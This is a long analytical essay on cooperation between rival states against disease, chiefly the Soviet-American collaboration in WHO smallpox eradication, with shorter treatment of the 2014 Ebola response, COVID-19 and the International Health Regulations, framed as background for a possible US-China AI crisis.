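# Health cooperation between rival states: smallpox eradication, the 2014 Ebola response and what they imply for an AI crisis

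## What counts as cooperation between rivals on disease

Rival states have sometimes worked together against infectious disease while opposing each other on most other matters. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union and the United States both backed the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, in its campaign to eradicate smallpox. In 2014, the United States led a large response to an Ebola epidemic in West Africa, and China, Cuba and Russia also sent help. The United States and China did not work together in this way during the COVID-19 pandemic. This record matters beyond medicine because the United States and China may one day have little time to respond to an emergency caused by an artificial intelligence (AI) system.

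Rivals are states that treat each other as strategic competitors or adversaries, whether or not they are at war. The Soviet Union and the United States were rivals in the 1960s, and China and the United States are rivals today. The same two rivals can cooperate against one disease and quarrel over another.

### The three diseases

Smallpox spread from person to person, mostly through fairly long face-to-face contact, and killed about three in ten people who caught it, according to *About Smallpox*, a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Patients became infectious only once a fever had begun, according to WHO's *Smallpox*, and a distinctive rash followed within days. The eradication campaign's main tool was a vaccine, which the English doctor Edward Jenner had created in 1796. By 1958 the Soviet Union could offer freeze-dried doses that kept in hot climates. Smallpox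 was still killing about two million people a year then, according to *Smallpox Eradication*, a case study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

Ebola reaches people from wild animals such as fruit bats. It then spreads through direct contact with the blood or other body fluids of infected people, or with bedding and surfaces soiled with those fluids. People cannot pass it on before they have symptoms. On average it kills about half of those who fall ill, though the share has ranged from 25% to 90% across past outbreaks, according to WHO's *Ebola disease*. No vaccine was licensed in 2014, so health workers had to rely on isolating patients, tracing their contacts and burying the dead safely. Regulators first approved an Ebola vaccine in 2019, and it protects against only one of the viruses that cause the disease.

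COVID-19 spreads through the air in droplets and fine particles that infected people breathe out, often before they feel ill. Before vaccines, it killed roughly one in a hundred infected people or fewer, though the risk was far higher for the old. No vaccine existed when the first cases appeared in the Chinese city of Wuhan in December 2019, and mass vaccination began about a year later. COVID-19 is much harder to stop at its source than Ebola because people carry it onto aeroplanes without knowing they are infected. Despite its low death rate, it has killed many times more people than all Ebola outbreaks combined.

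These differences shaped what states could offer one another. A smallpox vaccine already existed, and the work was to pay for it and get it to everyone who needed it. In the 2014 Ebola outbreak, outsiders could bring beds, laboratories and trained staff, but no vaccine was ready for general use. In early 2020, every government wanted the same masks, tests and eventual vaccines for its own people at the same time.

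### Eradication and containment

The smallpox campaign aimed at eradication, which means deliberately and permanently reducing a disease to zero cases worldwide. The Ebola response aimed at containment, which means stopping an outbreak from spreading further.

CSIS counts seven attempts to eradicate a human disease, of which only the smallpox campaign has succeeded. A disease is a candidate only if doctors can recognise it easily anywhere, if it infects and spreads through humans alone, and if a vaccine or some other means can interrupt its spread. Malaria did not qualify because mosquitoes carry it. One country that stays out can keep the disease alive for everybody, so a campaign needs almost every government in the world to take part for years, including governments that distrust each other. If it succeeds, countries can eventually stop vaccinating.

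Containing an outbreak requires less agreement than eradicating a disease, but more speed. A few capable states can carry out most of the response if the affected country lets them in, and the response can still succeed if a rival does not take part. The goal therefore affects how much cooperation a case can demonstrate, regardless of what the rivals did.

### The WHO and its rules

The WHO sets health standards, gives countries technical help and coordinates emergency responses. Its governing body is the World Health Assembly, a yearly meeting of member states' health ministers. An executive board oversees the Assembly's decisions and a permanent staff carries them out, with six regional organisations and many country offices beneath them. Panels of doctors and scientists from around the world advise the staff, and specialists from hostile countries get to know each other through these panels.

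Votes in the World Health Assembly can decide whether a programme goes ahead. According to the history magazine Origins, the expanded smallpox campaign of 1967 passed by only two votes. But the WHO cannot force its members to do anything, and it has little money. Before the American withdrawal, CSIS put the WHO's budget at about that of one large American hospital.

The US government announced in January 2026 that it had left the WHO, and gave the organization's handling of COVID-19 as one reason (CDC, *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal*, 2026). As of April, the WHO still described the American notice as pending before its governing bodies. The withdrawal has made China the largest payer of assessed contributions, the dues that members owe, though China's voluntary donations remained low in 2025 (The Star, *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?*, 2026).

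The central rules for outbreaks are the International Health Regulations, which bind 196 countries, according to WHO's *International Health Regulations*. The World Health Assembly adopted the first version in 1969 for six diseases and by 1981 had cut the list to cholera, yellow fever and plague, according to the Pan American Health Organization's *International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024). A new version in 2005 replaced the list with coverage of any event that might become an international emergency. The smallpox campaign predated these broader rules, which were in force during the responses to Ebola in 2014 and to COVID-19.

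The system works in steps, which WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005) lays down:

- A state that detects an unusual health event on its territory assesses it against a standard checklist. If the event may amount to an international emergency, the state must notify the WHO within 24 hours of that assessment. It must then keep sending details such as laboratory results and numbers of cases and deaths.
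- The WHO may also act on reports from other sources. It asks the state concerned to verify them, and the state has 24 hours to give a first reply.
- The WHO's Director-General decides whether the event is an international health emergency, formally a "public health emergency of international concern". The term means an extraordinary event that puts other states at risk through the spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response.
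- The Director-General then issues temporary recommendations, for example on travel and trade. They are advice, and states may ignore them.

Before deciding whether to declare an emergency, the WHO Director-General consults the state where the outbreak is happening and a committee of experts. If that state disagrees, it can delay the process by at most 48 hours. The WHO declared an emergency over Ebola in August 2014 and over COVID-19 in January 2020.

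The first step is the weak point, because the WHO depends on governments to report bad news about themselves. Amendments that the Assembly adopted in 2024 strengthen the rules a little. Under the new wording, printed in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), the WHO "should" share what it knows with other countries if a state refuses its offer of help and the risk is large enough. The old text only allowed it to do so. The amendments also create a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", for a communicable disease that is spreading widely or likely to, threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies, and requires rapid joint action. The amended text has applied to 182 of the 196 countries since September 2025.

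### Cooperation and its neighbours

In *After Hegemony* (1984), the political scientist Robert Keohane wrote that governments cooperate when they adjust their behaviour to the actual or expected preferences of others, with the result that each regards the other's policy as helping it reach its own goals. They do not need to share motives, be friends or gain equally. Keohane also argued that cooperation arises only where policies conflict or might conflict, since otherwise governments would have nothing to adjust. On this view, it is normal to look for cooperation between rivals.

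Keohane mainly contrasts cooperation with harmony, in which each state pursues its own interest without regard for the others and still helps them. The Soviet government made smallpox vaccination compulsory in 1919 for domestic reasons and had cleared the disease from its territory by 1936. Its neighbours benefited, without any diplomacy, because the country no longer exported smallpox. But states can want the same outcome without being in harmony. By the late 1950s both superpowers would have welcomed a world without smallpox, but the United States was putting its effort into malaria and saw the smallpox plan as a Soviet project. Without adjustment, their policies would not have eradicated the disease.

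The later smallpox campaign included a small example of the adjustment that cooperation requires. Specialists from the United States, the Soviet Union, Canada, Britain and the Netherlands wrote a single manual for making and testing the vaccine. Producers everywhere, on both sides of the Cold War, could then work to one standard.

Parallel action, in which states work on the same problem in the same place without adjusting to each other, can look like cooperation. Suppose two rival governments each fly a field hospital to the same city during an epidemic. Each chooses its own site, treats whoever comes and reports to its own capital. The city is better off with two hospitals than with one, but the governments have not cooperated. They would start cooperating if they divided the districts between them or pooled their laboratory results. A useful test is whether either government would have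 done anything differently if the other had not been there.

The test is hard to apply because governments can adjust to each other without talking. In *Conceptualizing Interstate Cooperation*, Graefrath and Jahn distinguish cooperation through tacit coordination from cooperation through explicit coordination, and both from joint action, in which states pursue a common goal together. The 1972 treaty in which the superpowers limited their missile defences was explicit coordination. Their restraint over anti-satellite weapons in the same period was tacit, because no treaty on such weapons required it and each held back expecting the other to do the same. A state that quietly sends doctors to one stricken country because a rival is already working in a neighbouring one has adjusted in the same way. An observer who sees only the two deployments cannot tell this from parallel action, so calling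 it cooperation requires evidence of why each government chose as it did.

Often one state leads and others follow. The WHO's malaria campaign of the 1950s worked largely like this. The United States was a major source of its money and expertise, and much of the work was in Southeast Asia, where Washington wanted more influence. Keohane counts such arrangements as cooperation, though lopsided, provided that the partners actually adjust their policies. A leader can supply the plan and most of the resources, which spares everyone a long negotiation. But a rival working in the same country is not necessarily following the leader's plan, and may be running a separate operation.

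### Two cases of different kinds

In the smallpox campaign, two adversaries worked together for many years. The Soviet Union supplied most of the vaccine and the United States much of the money and staff, and their officials had to keep settling differences. In the 2014 Ebola response in West Africa, one power led and rivals were present. Smallpox is therefore better evidence on whether adversaries can sustain a common programme, while Ebola is better evidence on what happens when an emergency leaves no time to build one. Success against Ebola does not by itself show that the rivals cooperated.

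The main events run as follows.

| Year | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1948 | The WHO's constitution takes effect as the Cold War begins | CSIS |
| 1949 | The Soviet Union and its allies leave the WHO in protest at American influence | CSIS |
| 1953 | The WHO's Director-General, Brock Chisholm, proposes a worldwide smallpox campaign; the idea fails | Origins |
| 1956 | The Soviet Union returns | CSIS |
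| 1958–1959 | The Soviet deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, revives the proposal, and the WHO sets up a smallpox programme with little money | CSIS, Origins |
| 1967 | The expanded campaign begins, with strong American support | CSIS |
| 1977 | The last natural case occurs, in Somalia | WHO |
| 1980 | The World Health Assembly declares smallpox eradicated | Origins |
| 2005 | The Assembly adopts the modern International Health Regulations, in force from 2007 | WHO |
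| 2014 | Ebola spreads from Guinea to Liberia and Sierra Leone, in the largest epidemic of the disease on record | WHO |
| 2020 | COVID-19 spreads worldwide; the United States accuses the WHO of favouring China and temporarily halts its funding | CSIS |
| January 2026 | The United States announces that it has completed its withdrawal from the WHO | CDC |
| May 2026 | Laboratories confirm a new Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda | WHO |

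The 2026 Ebola epidemic is still growing. The Bundibugyo virus causes it, a species of Ebola for which no vaccine or specific treatment exists, according to WHO's *Ebola* (2026). By 2 December the Democratic Republic of the Congo had 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 confirmed deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), and the WHO's emergency declaration remained in force. The United States, which led the response in 2014, is no longer a member of the WHO, which coordinates the current response.

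Rival states have sometimes cooperated against disease and sometimes failed to. The question is which conditions made the difference, and how firmly so few cases can support an answer. The same question applies to an AI crisis between the United States and China. An AI crisis here means an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm so serious that governments must respond quickly, and in which the damage can cross borders. Such a crisis might meet some of the conditions that held for smallpox or Ebola but not others.

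## Why smallpox eradication came to serve both superpowers

The Soviet Union took almost no part in the WHO's first decade. The Soviet government and its allies walked out soon after the organisation began work, complaining that it sent too few resources to Eastern Europe, according to the historian Erez Manela in *A Pox on Your Narrative* (2010). Manela dates the departure to 1948, and CSIS dates it to 1949. *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966* (Fenner, Henderson and colleagues, 1988), a chapter in the WHO's official history of the campaign, *Smallpox and Its Eradication*, describes an absence from active participation between 1948 and 1957. These dates are the safest to use. The WHO's constitution had no provision for leaving, so the organisation went on counting the absent states as members.

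Brock Chisholm's 1953 smallpox plan, proposed while the Soviet Union was absent from the World Health Organization, would have cost about $131,000 a year. Delegates from nine countries, including the United States, Britain and India, replied that smallpox was a regional or even local problem. The World Health Assembly rejected the idea as unrealistic in 1955. That same year it adopted, almost without dissent, a plan to eradicate malaria that was far more expensive and far less likely to work.

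### The Soviet proposal of 1958

Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, came to the World Health Assembly in Minneapolis in May 1958. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had by then adopted a policy of "peaceful coexistence" with the West, and Zhdanov's delegation was the first Moscow had ever sent to the Assembly. Zhdanov began by complimenting his American hosts, quoting a letter in which President Thomas Jefferson told Edward Jenner that future nations would know smallpox only from history.

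The argument for eradication was financial. The Soviet Union no longer had smallpox of its own, but it still had to vaccinate everyone because travellers kept bringing the disease back. Every other smallpox-free country had to do the same. Eliminating the disease where it still circulated would cost less than vaccinating the rest of the world indefinitely. Zhdanov's report allowed ten years for eradication, while the accompanying resolution allowed only four or five. The Soviet Union initially offered the WHO 25 million doses of vaccine, and Cuba offered two million.

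Smallpox did enter the Soviet Union from abroad, but sources disagree on how often and from where. CSIS reports hundreds of cases a year from India and Pakistan. Fenner and colleagues count 537 cases between 1950 and 1957, or about 67 a year, and trace them to Afghanistan and Iran. Their account is better supported because it rests on a definite count, Manela names the same two countries, and both bordered Soviet Central Asia.

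Zhdanov had taken charge of communicable disease control in 1951 and had already studied which other infections the Soviet Union might eliminate. Fenner and colleagues credit the initiative to him personally, but Soviet officials also showed a draft to supporters inside the WHO in March 1958, according to *Re-assessing the Foundations* (Bhattacharya and Campani, 2019). The draft included a request for a special section at headquarters to help countries control smallpox, but the version the Assembly saw did not. In the debate, delegates from Ecuador and the Netherlands rated smallpox as important as malaria. The Australians and the Swiss worried about the cost, and the Assembly asked the Director-General to study it before going further.

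In 1959 Marcolino Candau, the Brazilian doctor who had succeeded Chisholm as Director-General in 1953, reported that about 977 million people lived where smallpox was endemic, meaning constantly present. Vaccinating them at ten cents each would cost $97.7 million. The Assembly approved the programme unanimously but set aside no special money for it. Manela notes that the American delegates said nothing during the discussion.

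### Malaria comes first

The American-backed malaria campaign relied on spraying the insecticide DDT to kill mosquitoes. The Soviet Union took no part in it, and Soviet officials saw it as a bid for American influence in poor countries, a suspicion Manela considers largely justified. When Khrushchev visited the United States in September 1959, an American briefing paper advised citing the malaria campaign as proof of American support for the WHO and inviting the Soviets to support such efforts.

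The smallpox programme had very little money and few staff. Manela puts its annual budget at $100,000 to $200,000. The accounts in Fenner and colleagues, which include spending by the WHO's regional body for the Americas, range from about $76,000 to $188,000 a year between 1960 and 1965. For several years the WHO's only full-time smallpox employees were one medical officer and a secretary, while the malaria division at headquarters had 28 professional staff. By the end of 1963, governments had given $7,880 in cash. UNICEF, the United Nations children's fund, had spent heavily on malaria eradication and declined to support a second campaign.

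Soviet delegates complained about this at one Assembly after another. In 1965 one of them, M. A. Akhmeteli, said malaria seemed to be the WHO's "favourite daughter" and smallpox a foster child.

By then the United States was becoming more supportive of eradication. In 1963 the American delegate C. L. Williams had called the sum planned for the following year far too small. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union joined Australia, Chile, India and Liberia in sponsoring a resolution that demanded a proper plan. Both superpowers were also helping India's mass vaccination campaign under separate agreements, the Soviets with vaccine and the Americans with Indian currency. Their aid to India was closer to parallel action than to cooperation, but their delegations at the Assembly were already working on the same resolution.

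Experts had turned to smallpox before politicians did. Malaria eradication relied on spraying DDT, but mosquitoes were becoming resistant to it and evidence was growing that it harmed wildlife. Smallpox, which infects only humans, required no spraying. When James Watt of the US Public Health Service asked fellow members of the American Public Health Association in 1962 which disease to eradicate, several chose smallpox. One of them, James Perkins of the National Tuberculosis Association, thought it would be healthy to "prove just once" that people could deliberately eradicate a disease.

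### Johnson's commitment

President Lyndon Johnson had political reasons to consider smallpox eradication. The Vietnam War was damaging America's reputation in the developing world, and the United Nations had declared 1965 International Cooperation Year. Johnson had promised to mark the year with new American efforts against disease, so his staff needed something to announce.

The WHO had chosen smallpox as the theme of World Health Day on 7 April 1965, and officials in Washington drafted a presidential message for it. Fenner and colleagues write that nothing came of the draft, but Manela, who used the papers in the Johnson library, finds that the White House issued it with small changes. Johnson made a firmer commitment on 18 May, during that year's World Health Assembly, when he declared the United States ready to work with other countries to make smallpox "a thing of the past by 1975".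 He gave few details and guaranteed no money.

American funding for smallpox eradication grew out of a measles programme. In 1961, American researchers tested a new measles vaccine in Upper Volta, now Burkina Faso. Other governments in the region asked for it, and by 1965 the US Agency for International Development (USAID) had agreed to help eleven of them and asked the CDC to provide technical staff. Donald Henderson, then a CDC epidemiologist, and several colleagues thought the plan made little sense, because these countries could not afford to keep vaccinating against measles after American aid ended. If they got rid of smallpox, the result might last. The CDC therefore proposed a larger regional programme to eradicate smallpox and control measles. The White House adopted the proposal and in November 1965 announced a campaign for 105 million people in 18 African countries.

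Fenner and colleagues conclude that the American commitment was "less a product of rational policy analysis" than a reluctantly accepted by-product of the measles campaign. Henderson, who co-wrote that account, was closely involved in the events. Manela gives more weight to Vietnam and to Johnson's wish for a visible act of international goodwill. The two accounts are compatible, since the White House wanted something cheap and uncontroversial and the CDC had a plan ready. But the timing depended a good deal on luck, so a similar political situation might not produce the same decision again.

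### Candau and the vote of 1966

The WHO's leadership was another obstacle. WHO staff believed that eradication required vaccinating at least 80% of the population, and in 1964 an expert committee raised the target to 100%. Candau had worked in Brazil and knew that vaccinators could not reach that share of people in the Amazon. The malaria campaign was also failing, and a second failure would have damaged the WHO's credibility.

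Bhattacharya and Campani compare two memoirs that differ on Candau's conduct. Henderson, who ran the smallpox programme from late 1966, portrays the Director-General as working behind the scenes to derail it. Isao Arita, the Japanese epidemiologist who later succeeded Henderson, recalls Candau defending the goal of eradication before the WHO's executive board in 1966. Candau's actions are consistent with both accounts, since he proposed the necessary funding to the Assembly while privately doubting that eradication was possible.

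Candau requested an extra $2.4 million for smallpox separately from the WHO's ordinary budget, so that delegates could accept or refuse it without affecting the rest. Refusing would show that their many resolutions in favour of eradication had not meant much. Most rich countries opposed large increases in United Nations budgets as a matter of policy, and the French delegate argued that the WHO should grow no faster than the economies of its main contributors. In May 1966 the Assembly voted on three proposals, each needing two-thirds of the votes cast.

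| Proposal | Total WHO budget for 1967 | Share for smallpox | For | Against | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | $50.0 million | about $1 million | 18 | 66 | 56 |
| United States | $50.4 million | $1.4 million | 36 | 54 | 60 |
| Director-General | $51.5 million | $2.4 million | 60 | 26 | 58 |

The third proposal's two-vote margin was the narrowest for any WHO budget up to the time Fenner and colleagues wrote. The Soviet Union had supported the French figure and the United States had proposed its own, both lower than the sum the campaign received. The delegates who spoke for the full sum came from 19 developing countries and from Finland, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. Support was especially strong among West and Central African states, which the United States had just promised to help, so American policy helped win a larger budget than American delegates had requested.

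Even after the vote, Candau told the WHO's regional directors privately that eradication might not be feasible. In July senior officials cut the headquarters travel budget for smallpox from $6,400 to $2,400 and the allowance for outside consultants from 23 months of work to three. They restored the money after Henderson, whom the WHO had recruited to run the programme, threatened not to take the job. The funded campaign began in January 1967.

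### What the Soviet Union wanted

The Soviet government had a direct interest in stopping smallpox beyond its southern border. Lenin had signed the decree on compulsory vaccination, and Soviet leaders treated the end of smallpox at home as evidence that their system worked. A worldwide campaign on the same lines would also promote that claim in newly independent countries.

The proposal also suited the Soviet Union, which was returning to the WHO and resented American influence there. Unable to take over the malaria campaign, it could still lead on another disease. Cooperation was easier in health than in most fields. The Soviets had worked with the League of Nations against typhus in the 1920s, years before they joined it, so cooperating with foreign doctors did not require a new policy.

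### What the United States wanted

Johnson's officials saw smallpox eradication as a cheap way to show goodwill while the war in Vietnam grew. CDC doctors wanted to prove themselves abroad. The United States also stood to gain commercially, because USAID required its projects to buy American equipment, and healthier countries might buy more American goods. Working through the WHO could also make American aid look less self-interested. CSIS records that Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador to the United Nations, remarked in 1957 that acting through the organisation earned the country "credit for practicing altruism instead of power politics".

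Johnson told the world that the programme was a way of rising above the Cold War, but at home officials sometimes described such work as a way of winning it. In one speech preserved in the files of the Johnson aide Joseph Califano, the speaker set aside "all soft-spoken questions of humanity and brotherhood" and appealed to self-interest. He or she argued that disease and poverty were the best breeding place for communism, that health aid could reach people behind any "Iron or Bamboo curtain", and that sick allies were of little use against communism. Manela notes the irony that, by this reasoning, the Soviets would be contributing to their own defeat by helping to eradicate smallpox.

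The speech is undated and concerns health aid in general, so it is poor evidence of why Johnson chose smallpox. It is better evidence of how officials could defend such spending to Americans who distrusted any joint work with Moscow. Each government expected to gain influence in the same countries, and they could not both fully succeed, but even the side that gained less would benefit from ending smallpox.

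### Why the last country matters

The economics of eradication also brought the two sides' interests together. Suppose that smallpox stops spreading in a country once a share *p** of its people are immune. If *p*₁ is the immune share in the first country, *p*₂ in the second and so on through all *N* countries, the world is free of smallpox only when

min(*p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ) ≥ *p**

Eradication depends on the country with the lowest vaccination coverage. A country that already has enough coverage to stop transmission adds nothing by vaccinating more of its own people. Economists call this a "weakest-link" public good. A public good is a benefit that everyone enjoys once it exists, whether or not they helped to pay for it. The weakest-link model is a simplification, because teams later stopped smallpox in places with low coverage by quickly finding and containing each outbreak, but every country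 still had to eliminate the disease.

Public goods usually suffer from free riding, in which states leave the work to others. Eradication is a weakest-link good, which leaves less room for this because no country can make up for another's failure by doing more at home. The weak point is the last country with the disease. Eliminating it there frees the whole world, but that country counts only the benefit to itself, as the economist Scott Barrett observed in a 2003 paper that The New Republic describes in *Disease Eradication and the Role of International Organizations*. Ethiopia came close to this position. By late 1975 it was the only country where smallpox was still endemic, and it had a mild strain that killed few people. It also had few roads and widespread civil strife. The US Public Health Service paid nearly $2 million for helicopters to help finish the work, according to Fenner and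 colleagues in *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*.

Money for eradication was hard to find, even though Barrett puts the worldwide benefits at more than 400 times the cost. *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett 2007) argues that theory predicts no free riding, either by countries that could eliminate smallpox themselves or by those asked to help the rest. Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance* summarises his explanation for the shortage as free riding among the donors. A dollar buys the same amount of vaccine whichever country gives it, so each donor can hope that another will pay. That hope should have mattered less to the United States, which stood to gain more than the entire cost and so would have profited even if it had paid alone.

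### What the United States paid and what it saved

Fenner and colleagues count $24.97 million in American contributions from 1967 to 1979, in cash, goods and direct aid. That excludes the American dues that helped fund the WHO's regular budget, which provided $33.6 million for smallpox over the same period. In 1966 the WHO calculated that the United States would owe about a third of the new smallpox allocation. If that share had held throughout, it would add about $11 million, for a total of roughly $36 million. CSIS gives a similar total of $32 million.

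Estimates of the cost of vaccination within the United States vary much more widely. CSIS puts the cost of controlling smallpox at $15 million to $20 million a year, and the WHO's executive board used a figure of $20 million in 1966. A later study by Sencer and Axnick, reported by Fenner and colleagues in *Lessons and Benefits*, put the cost far higher. In 1968 Americans received 14.2 million smallpox vaccinations at a cost of $92.8 million. Lost work, border checks, delayed ships and complications brought the total to $150.2 million. The vaccine killed nine people that year. Sencer and Axnick's estimate is the better basis because readers can see what it includes, though the conclusion also holds on the lower estimate.

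| Yearly cost of smallpox protection in the United States | Time to recover $36 million |
|---|---|
| $15–20 million (CSIS) | about 2 years |
| $92.8 million (vaccinations only, 1968) | under 5 months |
| $150.2 million (all costs, 1968) | about 3 months |

The savings continue every year. At $150.2 million a year, they take about 61 days to cover the United States' contribution of $24.97 million, and longer if its dues are included. Fenner and colleagues, whose figures these are, nevertheless repeat a claim that the country recovers everything it contributed every 26 days. That claim might work if its author adjusted the savings, but not the contributions, to the higher prices of the 1980s.

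Estimates of the whole campaign's cost also differ, mostly because they count different things. The $64 million in CSIS covers voluntary contributions. Fenner and colleagues add the WHO's regular budget and money from other United Nations bodies to reach $98 million in international spending, about twice what planners had expected in 1966. They estimate that the countries with smallpox spent up to $200 million more. The total of about $298 million is the figure to use for the campaign as a whole. The international share was little more than the United States spent on its own vaccinations in one year.

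These savings explain why eradication was in America's interest, but not why the United States waited until 1965, since Zhdanov had made the same argument seven years earlier. Part of the cost, such as $41.7 million in lost work, never appeared in a government budget, and in 1966 officials were still using an estimate that was far too low. They also had good reason to doubt that eradication would work, having watched the malaria campaign fail. The large shared saving made cooperation worthwhile for both superpowers, but bringing the United States in also took politics and a plan that experts believed in.

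### The part other countries played

Bhattacharya and Campani object to the usual history of smallpox eradication. They argue that the official history and the memoirs of American participants treat the years after 1967 as the real campaign and pass quickly over the years before. Several of the people who wrote the official history had run the later programme, so they had reason to see it as the turning point. Bhattacharya and Campani also fault historians for relying on English-speaking participants and for viewing everything through the Cold War. They consider Manela's work more critical than most, but note that it still credits the success to American money and expertise combined with Soviet vaccine.

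In their account, work from 1957 to 1967 laid the foundations for eradication. Regional offices surveyed their member states, held conferences in Brazzaville and New Delhi, and arranged training in vaccine production. National governments paid for most of the early work and had their own reasons for doing it. In Brazil, for example, the military regime that seized power in 1964 saw a smallpox campaign as a way to gain international recognition. Progress in these years persuaded other governments to keep going.

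In the official history, Fenner and colleagues list 59 countries and territories with endemic smallpox in 1959 and 31 in 1967. The share of the world's people living in them fell from 59% to 31%. But China accounts for most of that fall. It eliminated smallpox in about 1961, before it joined the WHO, and the organisation could not confirm this until 1978. The early successes are therefore strong evidence that national campaigns could work, but weaker evidence that negotiations within the WHO made them work.

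The superpowers' share also looks smaller in the accounts for the later years. According to Fenner and colleagues, Sweden gave $15.7 million and the Soviet Union $8.8 million, although the Soviet figure is too low because donated vaccine was valued at about half of what it cost to make. Including an estimate of their WHO dues, the two superpowers together paid about a sixth of the $298 million, or about a fifth if the value of the Soviet gifts is doubled. Most of the money, and nearly all of the tens of thousands of workers, came from the countries that had the disease.

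Those countries could not stay free of smallpox on their own. The Central African Republic, Congo and Gabon had cleared it by 1956 but had epidemics again in 1961 and 1962. Peru lost its progress in 1963, when smallpox spread back from the Brazilian Amazon. However well a government ran its own programme, it still depended on its neighbours, some of which had neither the vaccine nor the money to eliminate the disease.

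## How Soviet and American officials ran the campaign together

From 1967, a small WHO office in Geneva had to combine Soviet vaccine with American money and staff. Henderson ran the office, and every year he needed vaccine from the Soviet government, which had wanted a Russian in his job.

### Vaccine, money and staff

The Soviet Union gave nearly 1.7 billion doses, most of them directly to countries with smallpox and the rest to a WHO fund, according to figures Manela takes from the official history.

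| Donor | Sent directly to countries, 1958–1979 (millions of doses) | Given through the WHO, 1967–1984 (millions of doses) | Total (millions of doses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1,400 | 298 | about 1,700 |
| United States | 190 | 2 | about 190 |
| All others | very few | 165 | about 165 |

The Soviet Union gave about five-sixths of the roughly two billion donated doses. CSIS puts the Soviet figure at 1.4 billion, which matches the direct gifts alone. The Soviet share of all the vaccine used was smaller than five-sixths, because countries with smallpox also made their own. By 1971 laboratories in the affected regions were producing about 250 million doses a year, according to *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*. Manela describes the two billion doses as the vaccine used in the whole campaign, which leaves out this local production.

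No other donor could easily have replaced the Soviet vaccine supply. Most industrialised countries made liquid vaccine in small laboratories, and it had to stay cold until use. The United States supplied 20 countries in west and central Africa but sent little vaccine elsewhere. Making vaccine in an industrialised country cost $30 to $40 per thousand doses in the early 1970s. At that price, 1.7 billion doses would have cost $51 million to $68 million, at least twice the value of all US contributions from 1967 to 1979 apart from WHO dues.

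Even with the Soviet donations, vaccine stocks were low until 1973. Some countries at times had only enough for another one or two weeks, though no programme stopped for lack of vaccine. In 1968 the WHO introduced a cheap forked needle that let vaccinators treat four or five times as many people from each vial.

The Soviet Union gave no cash to the WHO's smallpox fund, though field teams needed it for petrol, vehicle repairs and living allowances. The United States gave the fund $6.3 million in cash and spent much more on its own programme in Africa. It also provided more than 100 technical staff, according to CSIS, and the CDC kept paying Henderson's salary while he worked for the WHO.

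Both superpowers were hard to replace in the late 1960s but easier to replace by the mid-1970s. India was making more of its own vaccine, and Sweden eventually gave the WHO fund well over twice as much cash as the United States. But money was still short in February 1976, when Henderson wrote that he could not pay for the work in Ethiopia beyond April or May. USAID contributed $3 million for Ethiopia that year and the next.

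### The office in Geneva

For most of the campaign the Geneva office had ten people, four of them doctors, according to *The Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1967-1980*, another part of the official history. One of the doctors was normally Soviet: Georgii Nikolaevskii from 1967, Anatolii Slepushkin from 1971 and Alexander Gromyko from 1977. In 1976 another Soviet doctor, Ivan Ladnyi, became the Assistant Director-General responsible for the programme. Henderson, the American head of the office, then had a Soviet superior for about a year, until he left in 1977.

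The WHO never had more than 150 professional staff and consultants working on smallpox at once, while the countries employed as many as 150,000 workers. Henderson's office tried to answer every message from the field within 48 hours, but under WHO rules, letters between Geneva and a country passed through a regional office, and a reply could take months. During one vaccine shortage in Uganda, a telex through the proper channels took eight or nine weeks. To avoid such delays, staff sent copies of important messages directly.

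They could work like this partly because their superiors seldom intervened. Until Candau retired in 1973, they rarely met the Director-General. That made it hard to get money or win over regional directors, but it also let them change the programme's methods quickly and deal directly with officials in Moscow and Atlanta.

### Henderson and Venediktov

In a 2008 interview in the WHO's *Bulletin*, Henderson said that Candau asked for an American, and for Henderson in particular, so that the United States would share the blame when the campaign failed, as Candau expected it to. Balancing the superpowers had little to do with the choice. Henderson recalled being reluctant to go, but Manela cites an interview with David Sencer, then director of the CDC, that suggests Henderson wanted the job and manoeuvred for it.

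Soviet officials objected because they had proposed the campaign and thought a Russian should lead it. Henderson still had to ask them for vaccine, and at the World Health Assembly in May 1967 he approached Dmitry Venediktov, a deputy health minister and head of the Soviet delegation. Henderson later recalled Venediktov saying that the Soviets had checked him out, found him honest and a good scientist, and would support him fully.

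Venediktov could not formally promise vaccine for more than one year at a time, but he explained that in a planned economy, a factory given an annual quota would probably meet it every year. Henderson is the only source for this story, though the deliveries that followed are consistent with it. From then on, Henderson was careful to credit the Soviet Union with starting the campaign.

### Faulty vaccine and Soviet recruits

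A survey in 1967 found that much of the world's smallpox vaccine was poor. Some laboratories never tested whether it stayed potent in storage, and others checked its strength only by vaccinating a group of young children. The WHO responded by introducing quality control for all vaccine used in the programme, including vaccine that governments gave directly to each other. Two reference laboratories tested samples. The heat-resistance test at first took four weeks at 37°C, but in 1969 researchers showed that one hour at 100°C worked equally well.

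Some of the Soviet doses were ineffective. Henderson raised this privately with his Soviet counterparts and worked with them on controls where the doses were made. In a confidential memorandum of October 1968, which Manela found in the WHO archive, Henderson told colleagues that relations with the Soviets were "most satisfactory". He wrote that problems would be solved with time and persistence and should "not be openly discussed".

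The common standard probably made these conversations easier. Every producer's vaccine had to pass the same tests, so Henderson could raise a bad batch as a technical fault without singling out the Soviet Union. But discretion had a drawback, because health officials who received Soviet vaccine had good reason to want to know about any weakness in it.

Jobs also caused friction. The Soviet Union wanted more of its citizens on the programme, and Henderson wanted people who could do the work. He went to Moscow to help review the candidates, which meant the Soviets could gain posts while he kept some say over who filled them.

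### Laboratories in Moscow and Atlanta

Field teams sent specimens from suspected smallpox patients to Geneva. Once a week the office there sent a batch by air to either the CDC in Atlanta or the Research Institute for Viral Preparations in Moscow, alternating between them to avoid overloading either. The laboratories reported their results by telex or telephone, and Geneva passed them on to the country concerned. Soviet or American scientists might therefore determine whether a patient had smallpox, and each side relied on the other's work.

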